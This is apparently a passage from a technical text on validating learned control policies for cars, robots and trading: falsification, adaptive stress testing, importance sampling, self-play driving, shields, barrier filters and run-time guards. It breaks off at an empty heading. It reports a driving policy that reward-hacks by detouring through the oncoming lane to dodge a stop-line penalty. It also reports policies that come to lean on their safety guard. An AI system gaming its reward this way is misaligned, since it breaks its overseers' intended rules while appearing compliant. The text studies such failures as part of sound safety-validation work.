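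The same approach works for Markov chains. Storm can handle probabilities known only to lie within an interval (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). In the three-state example, if the risk of a crash in each close encounter lies between 0.0005 and 0.0011, the risk over 100 steps lies in about the same range. The requirement of 0.001 then remains unproved, and the engineer knows which probability to measure more precisely.

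Engineers can also monitor the assumptions while the system runs. A car could measure its deceleration each time it brakes, and stop relying on the proof if the value falls below 5. This helps only if the warning comes early enough, because a car that first detects the ice when it brakes for the lorry has no distance left to respond. In the corridor, a monitor would have needed some other way to detect the wall.

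Nobody can yet state a credible bound on the error of a model of a market or a child. Some properties can be proved without a model of the surroundings. Except when its fixed rule for unstable prices applies, Nasdaq's policy can change its waiting time by at most 0.5 milliseconds at each update, so it needs at least five updates to go from 2.5 milliseconds to 0.25, whatever other traders do. Proving that its fill rate stays high would require a model of how those traders respond. Proving such properties for a tutoring robot is harder still, because the probabilities of a child's answers change as the child learns, which makes any Markov chain fitted to past answers out of date.

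## Searching for failures in simulation

An engineer who cannot prove that a closed loop is safe can still look for failures, which only requires running a model of it. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, Waga (2020) points out that industrial systems are often too large and complex for exhaustive methods such as reachability analysis, so engineers use lighter methods that check only some of the possible behaviour. *Falsification* is the search for a scenario in which the policy breaks a requirement. Such a scenario is conclusive for that simulator because anyone can replay it, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

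### Following a score downhill

Falsification turns testing into an optimisation problem. The engineer chooses the scenario parameters to vary, a *robustness score* that measures how close a run came to breaking the requirement, and an algorithm that uses earlier scores to pick the next parameter values.

Suppose that a slower car cuts in ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The parameters are the gap $g$ at the cut-in and the other car's steady speed $v$. The policy responds after half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared until the speeds match. If $\Delta = 20 - v$ is the difference in speed, the smallest gap in metres is

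$$\rho(g, v) = g - 0.5\,\Delta - \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

A negative score means a crash. A search might go like this:

| Run | Gap at cut-in | Other car's speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 15 m/s | 25.4 |
| 2 | 20 m | 15 m/s | 15.4 |
| 3 | 20 m | 10 m/s | 6.7 |
| 4 | 15 m | 10 m/s | 1.7 |
| 5 | 15 m | 8 m/s | −3.0 |

A tester who recorded only crashes would see four identical passes and then a failure. The score shows after every run whether the last change made the outcome worse, and the algorithm uses it to choose where to search next. For a real policy there is no formula for the score, so each one requires a simulator run.

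The method depends on the score falling gradually as scenarios get closer to a failure. If a policy brakes well except when a white lorry stands against a low sun, the smallest gap stays safe until those conditions occur together, so the score can't guide the search towards them.

### The likeliest way to fail

A search that only lowers the score soon finds absurd scenarios, such as a car that cuts in one metre ahead and stops abruptly. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out a method that looks for the most probable path to a failure instead, and applied it to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. The method trains an adversary, a second policy that controls the disturbances around the system under test. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) explains that this reverses the usual arrangement, because the learning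 changes the environment until a fixed policy fails. The simulator only has to load a state, advance by one step, and report whether the run has ended and whether it ended in failure.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, give the adversary this reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision} \\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(a) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

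Here $p(a)$ is the probability density of the disturbance $a$, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance to another vehicle during the run. The constants $\alpha$ and $c$ set the penalty for failing to cause a crash. The $\log p(a)$ term makes the adversary prefer likely disturbances. If sensor errors follow a normal distribution, an error of $z$ standard deviations lowers the log-probability by $z^2/2$. One error of four standard deviations lowers it by 8, while four successive errors of 1.5 lower it by only 4.5 in total. If both cause a crash, the four smaller errors are about 33 times as likely ($e^{3.5}$), so the adversary should learn to use them.

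Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This bound holds only if the search really found the most likely failure, and it applies to each failure separately, so many slightly less likely failures can together make failure common. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that in practice the method tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same type of crash repeatedly. Building knowledge about driving into the search reduced both problems.

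Warner and colleagues, some of whom work at the trucking company Torc Robotics, tried the method on a commercial planner for self-driving lorries. The planner follows a hierarchy of rules rather than a learned policy, but the method would treat either as a black box. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts into the lorry's lane on a motorway while errors distort the lorry's estimate of the vehicle's position. At 50 metres, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The researchers compared random errors, errors chosen by a trained adversary, and errors from a generator that they repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous 30 per cent of its own sequences.

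| Source of errors | Runs | Runs ending in collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0% | not comparable |
| Trained adversary | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Retrained generator | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 94.6 per cent figure measures how well the adversary causes collisions, not how often the car would crash, because the adversary's error sequences are extremely improbable under the researchers' noise model. The results also depend heavily on the constant $\alpha$. In tuning, a value of 500 produced collisions in 45 per cent of runs, with a log-probability of −2,465, and a value of 10,000 produced them in 96 per cent, with a log-probability of −5,360.

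The error sequences in the generator's failures were about as likely as the random sequences, yet 2,000 random runs contained no failures. Any particular long sequence of errors is extremely improbable, so the chance of a crash depends on how many sequences lead to one, and this cannot be worked out from the likelihood of a single sequence. Avoiding four of the generator's nine collisions would have required harder braking than the lorry is capable of. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

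The crashes the adversary caused were still useful for diagnosis. They fell into three groups, and errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors. When the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres nearer or farther, the same adversary caused a collision in all 200 runs.

### Estimating the probability of a rare crash

An engineer who wants a crash rate needs a different calculation. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes that plain simulation needs about $1/p$ runs to produce a single event of probability $p$. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of a scenario $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability in the altered simulator, the estimate from $N$ runs is

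$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ crashes}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the vehicle in front brakes hard in one encounter in 1,000, and the policy crashes in one in 50 of those encounters and in no others. The true crash probability is 0.00002. In 10,000 plain runs, the expected number of crashes is 0.2, so the estimate will usually be zero. Now suppose the simulator makes the vehicle brake hard in half of the runs. Of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 contain hard braking and about 100 end in a crash. Each crash is given a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the extra braking, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00002, with a random error of about 10 per cent. Plain simulation would need 5 million runs for the same error.

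A poor choice of $q$ can hide a danger. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a wobbling cyclist, and the policy also crashes in one in 100 of these encounters. The true crash probability is then 0.00003. If the altered simulator produces a wobble only once in 100,000 runs, nearly every batch of 10,000 runs will contain no such crash and give an estimate a third too low. About one batch in 1,000 will contain one, and its weight of 100 will push the estimate up to 0.01. The estimates are correct on average over all batches, but an engineer usually has only one batch.

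*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) shows how researchers choose $q$ for driving. They start from a model of normal traffic, pick out the vehicle that poses the greatest threat at each moment, and give each of its possible manoeuvres a criticality:

$$\text{criticality} = P(\text{manoeuvre}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{manoeuvre})$$

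The vehicle then chooses from a weighted average of its normal behaviour and the critical manoeuvres. The method calculates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the driverless car. It would therefore not emphasise situations where a learned policy fails but a human would not. These situations can still occur because the mixture includes some normal behaviour, but the estimate may then need many more runs to settle.

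### Policies that learn to drive by self-play

In *self-play*, copies of one policy act as one another's traffic. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple that trains driving policies this way. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated world has up to 150 road users, all controlled by one network. The researchers used no recorded human driving and scripted no scenarios.

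Gigaflow varies its road users by giving each one random weights on the parts of its reward, such as avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights. Some therefore drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Up to 5 per cent occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. Pedestrians and cyclists are less varied. *SHRED* (2026) points out that they move by the same equations as the cars, so a pedestrian cannot step sideways.

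Without further training, the policy beat specialised systems on three benchmarks: CARLA, which has routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards, and nuPlan and Waymax, which start from short recordings of real traffic. The researchers reviewed the failures. In Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, and they judged that only five of these collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In more than half of the others, a simulated driver had made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the car. Most of the rest began with the car already in collision, typically with a pedestrian.

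In a separate test, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. Every road user in that test was a copy of the policy with its reward weights set to prioritise safety, and the simulator added less random noise than in training. The figure measures how well cautious copies of the policy drive among one another, so it is not comparable with real crash rates.

### Inspecting the violations by hand

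Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar policy for use in Tartu, Estonia. They trained it on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes, placing 32 vehicles at a time in an area 200 metres square. They compared two designs, Deep Sets and a transformer, each with about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow. In eight to ten days of training on one graphics processor, the Deep Sets network gained 630 years of driving experience and the slower transformer 57.

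The CARLA driving score combines the share of the route completed (in brackets) with a penalty for infractions:

| CARLA test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 (56%) | 29 (84%) | 93 (97%) |
| LAV | 27 (52%) | 17 (80%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 18 (36%) | 23 (67%) | 92 (99%) |

The transformer completes much more of each route than Deep Sets but incurs heavier penalties, so it scores worse on one test and no better on another. Gigaflow's policy is larger, has far more experience and trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, and any of these could explain why its results differ.

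To find out what the policy was doing wrong, the three researchers watched recordings of its violations:

| Violation | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Red light (110 cases) | about 84% | The car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction |
| | about 16% | The car used the oncoming lane to get round the stop line |
| Stop sign (117 cases) | 62% | The car did not stop, but there was nobody it needed to give way to |
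| | 24% | The car stopped to give way, but before or after the sign |
| | 14% | The car did not stop and created a danger |

Most of the red-light violations occur because the training penalty covers fewer cases than CARLA's. In training, a car loses reward if any part of it touches a stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes, so the policy can follow the rule it learned in training and still commit a violation.

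The remaining 16 per cent are cases of reward hacking. In the training simulator, a stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so a car that swings into the oncoming lane never touches it and is not penalised. The training reward therefore could not have exposed this trick. CARLA's score did count these cases, but it did not distinguish them from the harmless ones. An engineer who saw only the total might have increased the penalty for touching the line, which would have increased the incentive to take the detour. Sisask and colleagues propose a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red.

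The stop-sign violations occur because the researchers deliberately gave no penalty for failing to stop, since the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. They also found contradictory statements in the Gigaflow paper about whether its policy was penalised at stop signs, which makes that difference in scores hard to explain.

CARLA counts only violations of its own rules, so the researchers also built scenarios to look for other bad behaviour. In 63 of them, a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which vehicle gave way in only one scenario, so the policy was apparently ignoring the lines. In 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped 39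 per cent of the time. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it drove in front of them in 15 per cent of cases.

The inspection is also limited because the researchers judged their own policy, and another reviewer might not agree that a missed stop was harmless.

### Sharing the road with people

Two copies of one policy can decide who goes first at a junction by any convention they share, even one that no human follows. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained policies by self-play with no reward except +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, then put them among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys.

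To make the policy more human, they first trained a small network $\tau$ to imitate a sample of human driving. They then added a penalty to the usual loss from proximal policy optimisation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\bigl[ D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\bigr) \bigr]$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives each action the same probability as the imitator after an observation $o$, and it grows as the two diverge. The constant $\lambda$ sets its importance. The results on 10,000 unseen scenarios were:

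| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data added little. The share of fully successful journeys hardly changed, because the policy left the road more often. But at-fault collisions became milder, and the share with a change of speed above 15 mph fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. Discounting encourages a policy to rush, so adding the penalty raised the average number of steps from 38 to 64.

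The recorded vehicles do not react to the policy, so this tests how well the policy fits in with human paths and timing, not how people would respond to it. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier guided self-play with a much larger model of human driving and also obtained more human-like behaviour. Realistic driving can still be unsafe, though. Cornelisse and colleagues' imitation-only model scored highest for realism but had more at-fault collisions than the policies trained with 30 minutes of data.

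More self-play may not remove a policy's remaining failures. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that a well-trained policy usually repeats its mistake when it meets the same difficult situation again. Most of these failures are timeouts, in which the car keeps waiting for a gap or stays deadlocked with another vehicle. Their method returns to a moment before the failure, lets the policy retry in a more cautious or more assertive style, and trains it on retries that succeed without making anyone else crash, or crash sooner.

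### Opponents that find the weak spot

Testing a policy against typical traffic measures its average performance, but a policy that does well on average can still have a weakness that a particular opponent would exploit. In the simulated air hockey experiments of *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained only against one fixed opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1. But it lost 0.7 to 14.3 against an agent trained by self-play, which had not trained specifically to beat it.

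The difference was starker for the lorry planner, which had no collisions when errors were random but collided almost every time when an adversary had learned where to place them. Both results show that a policy's average performance against one set of opponents does not carry over to another. This matters most where somebody stands to gain from the policy's mistakes, as in a financial market. Neither result gives the probability of failure in ordinary use.

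Wei and colleagues mention two recent methods that train a driving policy against traffic that has learned to make the policy fail. This can remove weaknesses, but the same traffic is then a poor test because the policy was trained against it. An adversary trained from scratch against the finished policy would give stronger evidence.

### From the simulator to the road

Moving a policy is difficult even between two simulators. Sisask and colleagues' early policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because its cars respond differently to the controls. The policies could drive there only after the researchers varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent during training, without giving the policy the values.

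As policies improve, the simulator's own faults also make up a larger share of the recorded failures. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that, once their policies rarely failed, rare software bugs accounted for most of the recorded collisions and departures from the road. In some cases, the simulator recorded a car as leaving the road because it had crossed a gap of less than a millimetre between two lanes on the map. A search for failures will find such errors as readily as real weaknesses in the policy, so somebody has to check the results.

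The results of a search also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. Chang and colleagues report that traffic models based on imitation can cause collisions that are not the fault of the policy under test. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes crash simulations in which drivers often make no emergency response and so collide too aggressively. Both kinds of traffic can make a harmless policy look dangerous, while traffic that always gives way would make a dangerous policy look safe.

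Most self-play simulators give the policy a list of positions and speeds, while a car gets camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained policies on simple images that show vehicles as boxes, then adapted only the vision part of the network to real camera data. In a photorealistic simulator built from real scenes, their best policy completed 50.1 per cent of the route on average, and 35.4 per cent in the hardest category.

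The carmaker Xiaomi has put a policy trained with self-play on a small fleet. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a demonstration on a crowded urban road but gives no count of collisions or human interventions. Self-play improved the policy's nuPlan score only slightly, which its developers attribute to the benchmark's rule-following cars. If they are right, a policy could behave better around people and barely improve its score on this standard test.

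An operator with many cars on the road, such as Waymo, can check its simulator by recreating real encounters and comparing the outcomes. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much of a simulated crash rate is due to the simulator rather than the policy.

### When a search finds nothing

Zero crashes in 2,000 random runs puts an upper limit on the plausible crash rate. If the probability of a crash in each run is $p$, the chance of 2,000 clean runs is $(1-p)^{2000}$, which falls to 5 per cent at $p = 0.0015$. The lorry planner's crash rate in that scenario is therefore below 0.15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At that limit, a lorry that met ten such cut-ins a day would crash about once every ten weeks.

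To show a failure rate below one in a million, the researchers would need about 3 million runs without a failure. Their 2,000 runs took 26 hours, so 3 million would take one machine about four and a half years, or 1,600 machines about a day. Importance sampling can shorten this. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives bounds that give both a margin of error and the confidence that the estimate lies within that margin.

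All such bounds depend on the assumed probabilities. The lorry study draws a new position error at every step, so its random runs almost never place the other vehicle 2 metres too far away for several seconds in a row. A badly calibrated sensor could do that on every journey, and the 2,000 clean runs are little evidence of how the planner would perform with such a sensor.

A guided search has no comparable formula, because it does not draw its runs at random. It may find no failures because the policy is sound, because the score did not steer it towards failures, or because the engineer fixed a parameter that had to vary to expose one. Engineers can test the search by planting a known fault in a copy of the policy, such as a failure to brake for one type of vehicle within one range of speeds, and running the same search for the same time. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure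 to find faults in the original policy is weak evidence that the policy has no similar faults.

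## Checking and overriding actions at run time

A policy can go into use with faults that no search has found. Engineers can limit the damage with a *run-time guard*, a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. Their proofs then only have to cover the guard, which can be as small as one line of arithmetic, and not the large network. The learned cruise controller from Interstate 24 has a simple guard, a fixed rule for emergency braking.

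A guard can also be kept after the policy network is retrained, unlike a proof about the old network, because it treats both networks' outputs alike. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts guards by how they handle unsafe actions. Some replace an unsafe action with any safe one, some change it to the nearest safe one, and some remove unsafe actions from the list before the policy chooses.

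### Shields computed from a rule and a model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a guard called a *shield* from a temporal-logic rule and a coarse model of the surroundings. Their algorithm turns the rule and model into a game in which, at each step, the surroundings make any move the model permits and the shield picks an action. The algorithm finds every state from which the shield can follow the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do. At run time, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of this set of states.

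One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off up to 1 litre a second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The shield never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because users could draw off 3 litres before a closed valve can reopen. The algorithm derived both limits, neither of which is in the rule, by planning ahead, and the learner is free to find the cheapest heating schedule within them.

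Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive around a block. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The shield's only input was which walls lay within 60 pixels of the car, so the problem was far simpler than driving on a road. Marzari and colleagues note that shields have so far worked mainly in small, discrete settings.

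Some shields allow a little risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks those above a chosen threshold. In a small grid world with a slippery edge beside lava, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both prevented nearly all falls during training. An agent trained without a shield kept falling in but still earned a reasonable reward, so reward alone was not evidence of safety.

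A shield's guarantee holds only if the model is right. If the real valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres in three seconds and overflow the tank. The algorithm does not guard against this, because it counts any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the shield.

### Switching to a backup controller

Another design adds a simple backup controller. The guard simulates the policy's proposed action for one step, then the backup taking over. If the backup can keep the system safe from there, the guard allows the proposed action. Otherwise the backup takes control immediately.

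*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) uses this design to keep a pendulum within about one radian of upright. The backup is a single formula that sets a force against the tilt, proportional to its angle up to a maximum. The guard simulates up to 100 steps of the backup before accepting an action.

Suppose the car approaching the stalled lorry at 20 metres per second has a backup that brakes at 6 metres per second squared and so needs 33.3 metres to stop. The policy's chosen action is to hold speed for another second. At a gap of 55 metres the guard allows this, because 35 metres will remain. At 35 metres it blocks the action, because only 15 would remain, and the backup stops the car 1.7 metres from the lorry. The guard leaves the policy in control until the last possible moment, so the passengers feel the full force of the backup's braking.

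The backup controller can itself be a neural network. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a backup policy for a simulated vehicle. They checked each proposed action by simulating the backup until the vehicle reached a state known to be safe, such as standing still. Because the guarantee comes from this simulation, a badly trained backup makes the guard intervene more often but does not make the vehicle unsafe. The vehicle had no safety violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A guard that instead used a network's estimate of whether a state was safe needed less computation but let some violations through.

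### Filtering with a control barrier function

A *control barrier function* is a number $h$ that measures how much safety margin is left. For the car it can be the gap minus the distance the car needs to stop from speed $v$ when it brakes at rate $b$:

$$h = \text{gap} - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The car is safe while $h$ is zero or more. The filter permits $h$ to fall, but only at a rate no greater than its current value:

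$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -h$$

This uses a rate constant of 1 per second. A larger constant would let the car approach the limit faster. The closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it cannot fall at all. So if $h$ starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

To apply the rule, the filter turns it into a limit on the acceleration $a$. The lorry is stationary, so the gap shrinks at rate $v$, while the stopping distance changes at rate $va/b$. Putting both into the rule gives

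$$-v - \frac{va}{b} \ge -h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $b = 6$, the limits at 20 metres per second are:

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.67 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

At a gap of 40 metres, the filter makes the car brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder. If the policy outputs holding speed or braking at 3, the filter changes the action to braking at 4, the nearest permitted value. It does not change an output of braking at 8. Unlike the switch to a backup controller, the filter starts slowing the car gently at 53 metres and tightens the limit as the gap closes.

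To verify this filter, an engineer also has to show that the car can always obey it. The limit never drops below −6 metres per second squared while $h$ is zero or more, so brakes that can deliver that deceleration are enough. This argument holds for any policy behind the filter.

The argument depends on the filter updating continuously. If it updated only once a second, it would let the car accelerate at 2 metres per second squared from a gap of 60 metres. One second later the car would be 39 metres from the lorry, travelling at 22 metres per second, and it would need 40.3 metres to stop. Engineers therefore run such filters many times a second or add a margin to $h$.

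### When the barrier function is a neural network

A car behind a stationary lorry has a simple formula for its safety margin. Many robots have none, so researchers train a network to serve as the barrier function and then have to prove that it works. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, state the conditions with the sign reversed, so that a positive value means danger. If $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ under the policy, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, the function $B$ must satisfy

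$$B(x) \le 0 \text{ at every starting state}, \qquad B(x) > 0 \text{ at every unsafe state}, \qquad B(x') \le \lambda B(x) \text{ elsewhere}$$

The last condition applies at every state that is not unsafe. The function's value therefore starts at or below zero and stays there throughout a journey, so the journey never reaches an unsafe state. The usual training method alternates between a learner, which proposes a function, and a checker, which searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions. Each such state becomes a new training example. The proof is complete when the checker shows that no such state exists.

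A function that meets these conditions certifies one fixed policy, so that policy needs no overriding. In a filter, the conditions must instead hold for at least one available action in every safe state. Both versions require a proof about a neural network. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned barriers move the work of verification rather than remove it. Learned barriers help most when the barrier network is much smaller than the policy.

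A new obstacle can invalidate the certificate. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate only around the obstacle and, if that fails, also retrain the policy there. Their method worked for all five obstacles they added across four simulated benchmarks, taking tens of seconds on average, whereas retraining from scratch mostly failed. The repaired systems earned 16.2 per cent less reward than the original policies. The method could suit a mine where a boulder blocks part of a road, but a car that meets a new obstacle at 20 metres per second has only a few seconds to respond.

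### What guards cost in performance

In theory, a guard need not reduce the reward a safe policy can earn. Oh and colleagues consider a perfect guard, which intervenes only if the proposed action could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. This guard prevents every failure and leaves policies that never fail unchanged, so the best policy behind it is as good as the best safe policy without it. They also prove that standard learning algorithms still converge behind the guard. In their experiments, policies trained behind their two imperfect guards earned as much reward as policies trained without one, and sometimes more.

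A guard added after training can be expensive. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, put a barrier filter on a real robot arm that had learned from demonstrations. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in its way. Without the filter it hit the obstacle in every trial, and with the filter it never did. Each figure below is the share of 20 trials in which the arm finished its task:

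| Task and model | No filter | Filter added | Filter, plus training on several ways round obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 90% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift. The filter pushed the arm off the paths in its training data, and the policy had not been trained to continue from there. Training on several routes round an obstacle largely solved this, with the same total number of demonstrations. The filter was still needed, because without it the π0.5 model trained this way hit the obstacle in 35 per cent of its sponge trials.

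*Deep reinforcement learning* proposes training the policy with the guard active as another remedy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a policy trained without the filter earns less reward because it has not adapted to the filter.

A policy trained with a guard can come to depend on it. The 2022 ablation study trained ten agents in each set-up. In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, agents trained with a guard succeeded in 92 per cent of tests with the guard on and 34 per cent with it off. When training also included a small penalty for each intervention, they succeeded in 73 per cent with the guard on and 46 per cent with it off. In a three-dimensional version of the task, agents trained with the penalty did as well without the guard as with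 it. Agents trained on a pendulum task never became dependent on the guard.

Alshiekh and colleagues explain how a policy can come to depend on its shield. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, the shield substitutes a safe one. If the learner credits the resulting reward to the original proposal, unsafe proposals can become part of the best policy. This does no harm as long as the shield stays on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the part of the learner that estimates future reward on the action the system actually took.

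### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo says a separate AI-based system in its cars checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The system acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision.

The layer is larger and more complex than the guards that are easy to verify. Waymo says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Any learned part could have the same kinds of hidden fault as the Driver, and would be as hard to check.

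Waymo also calls the layer independent, but its December 2025 account suggests that the independence is limited. In Waymo's foundation model, one component, the World Decoder, predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's path and produces signals for validating that path. A single error in the decoder could therefore spoil both the path and the signals used to check it.

Neither account says which limits the layer enforces, what the car does after a rejection, or how often rejections happen. The rejection rate would be especially useful because it would show how much of the cars' safety record depends on the layer.

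### Limits and halts in trading

In US financial markets, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have guards that block certain orders. These are orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a client with its own trading program cannot switch them off.

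The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. They must also have a throttle that counts how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of repeats, disables the system until a designated employee turns it back on. Finally, they must have a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue.

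Exchanges have their own halts. American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close before 3.25 pm, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent.

These guards use only prices and the policy's orders, so they are easy to apply to a neural network. However, a learned policy can still lose money steadily, or push prices up or down, with orders that each pass every check.

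### Shared sensors and wrong models

A guard often relies on the same sensors as the policy. Huang and colleagues' filter locates obstacles with the robot's own cameras. If a car's sensors place the lorry at 50 metres when it is at 40, the barrier filter requires braking at only 1 metre per second squared instead of 4. If the sensors miss the lorry, the filter allows any action. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, made the same point about AI in general when he told Axios that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much".

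Engineers can allow for a known error. If the measured gap may be 2 metres too long, they can subtract 2 metres before calculating $h$, which changes the limit at 40 metres from −4 to −4.6. If the cameras miss a lorry, the guard could still stop the car using data sent directly from a radar.

The guard's model of the car can be wrong, just as a proof's can. If the brakes deliver only 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, a filter that assumes 6 still requires braking at only 4 from 40 metres, and a policy that brakes no harder than required will hit the lorry. Engineers can build the filter for the weakest braking they expect, but it will then intervene earlier on dry roads.

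### When there is no safe fallback

Oh and colleagues could guarantee safety because their simulated vehicle is safe once it stops. A car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard to the driver behind. Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer, but the backup then has to find a gap in the next lane and predict how other drivers will respond, which makes it harder to verify. The car could instead ask a person for help, but people also make mistakes, as a remote assistant did in a case involving a school bus.

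Traders face a similar problem. If a kill function stops a program halfway through selling a million shares, the owner still holds the other half and loses money if the price keeps falling. In August 2012, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million. The program was not a learned policy, but cancelling a learned policy's orders would not undo its trades either. A broker can prepare a better fallback for an unfinished sale, such as a fixed schedule that sells the remaining shares in equal portions over the rest of the day.

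### Interventions that hide a bad policy

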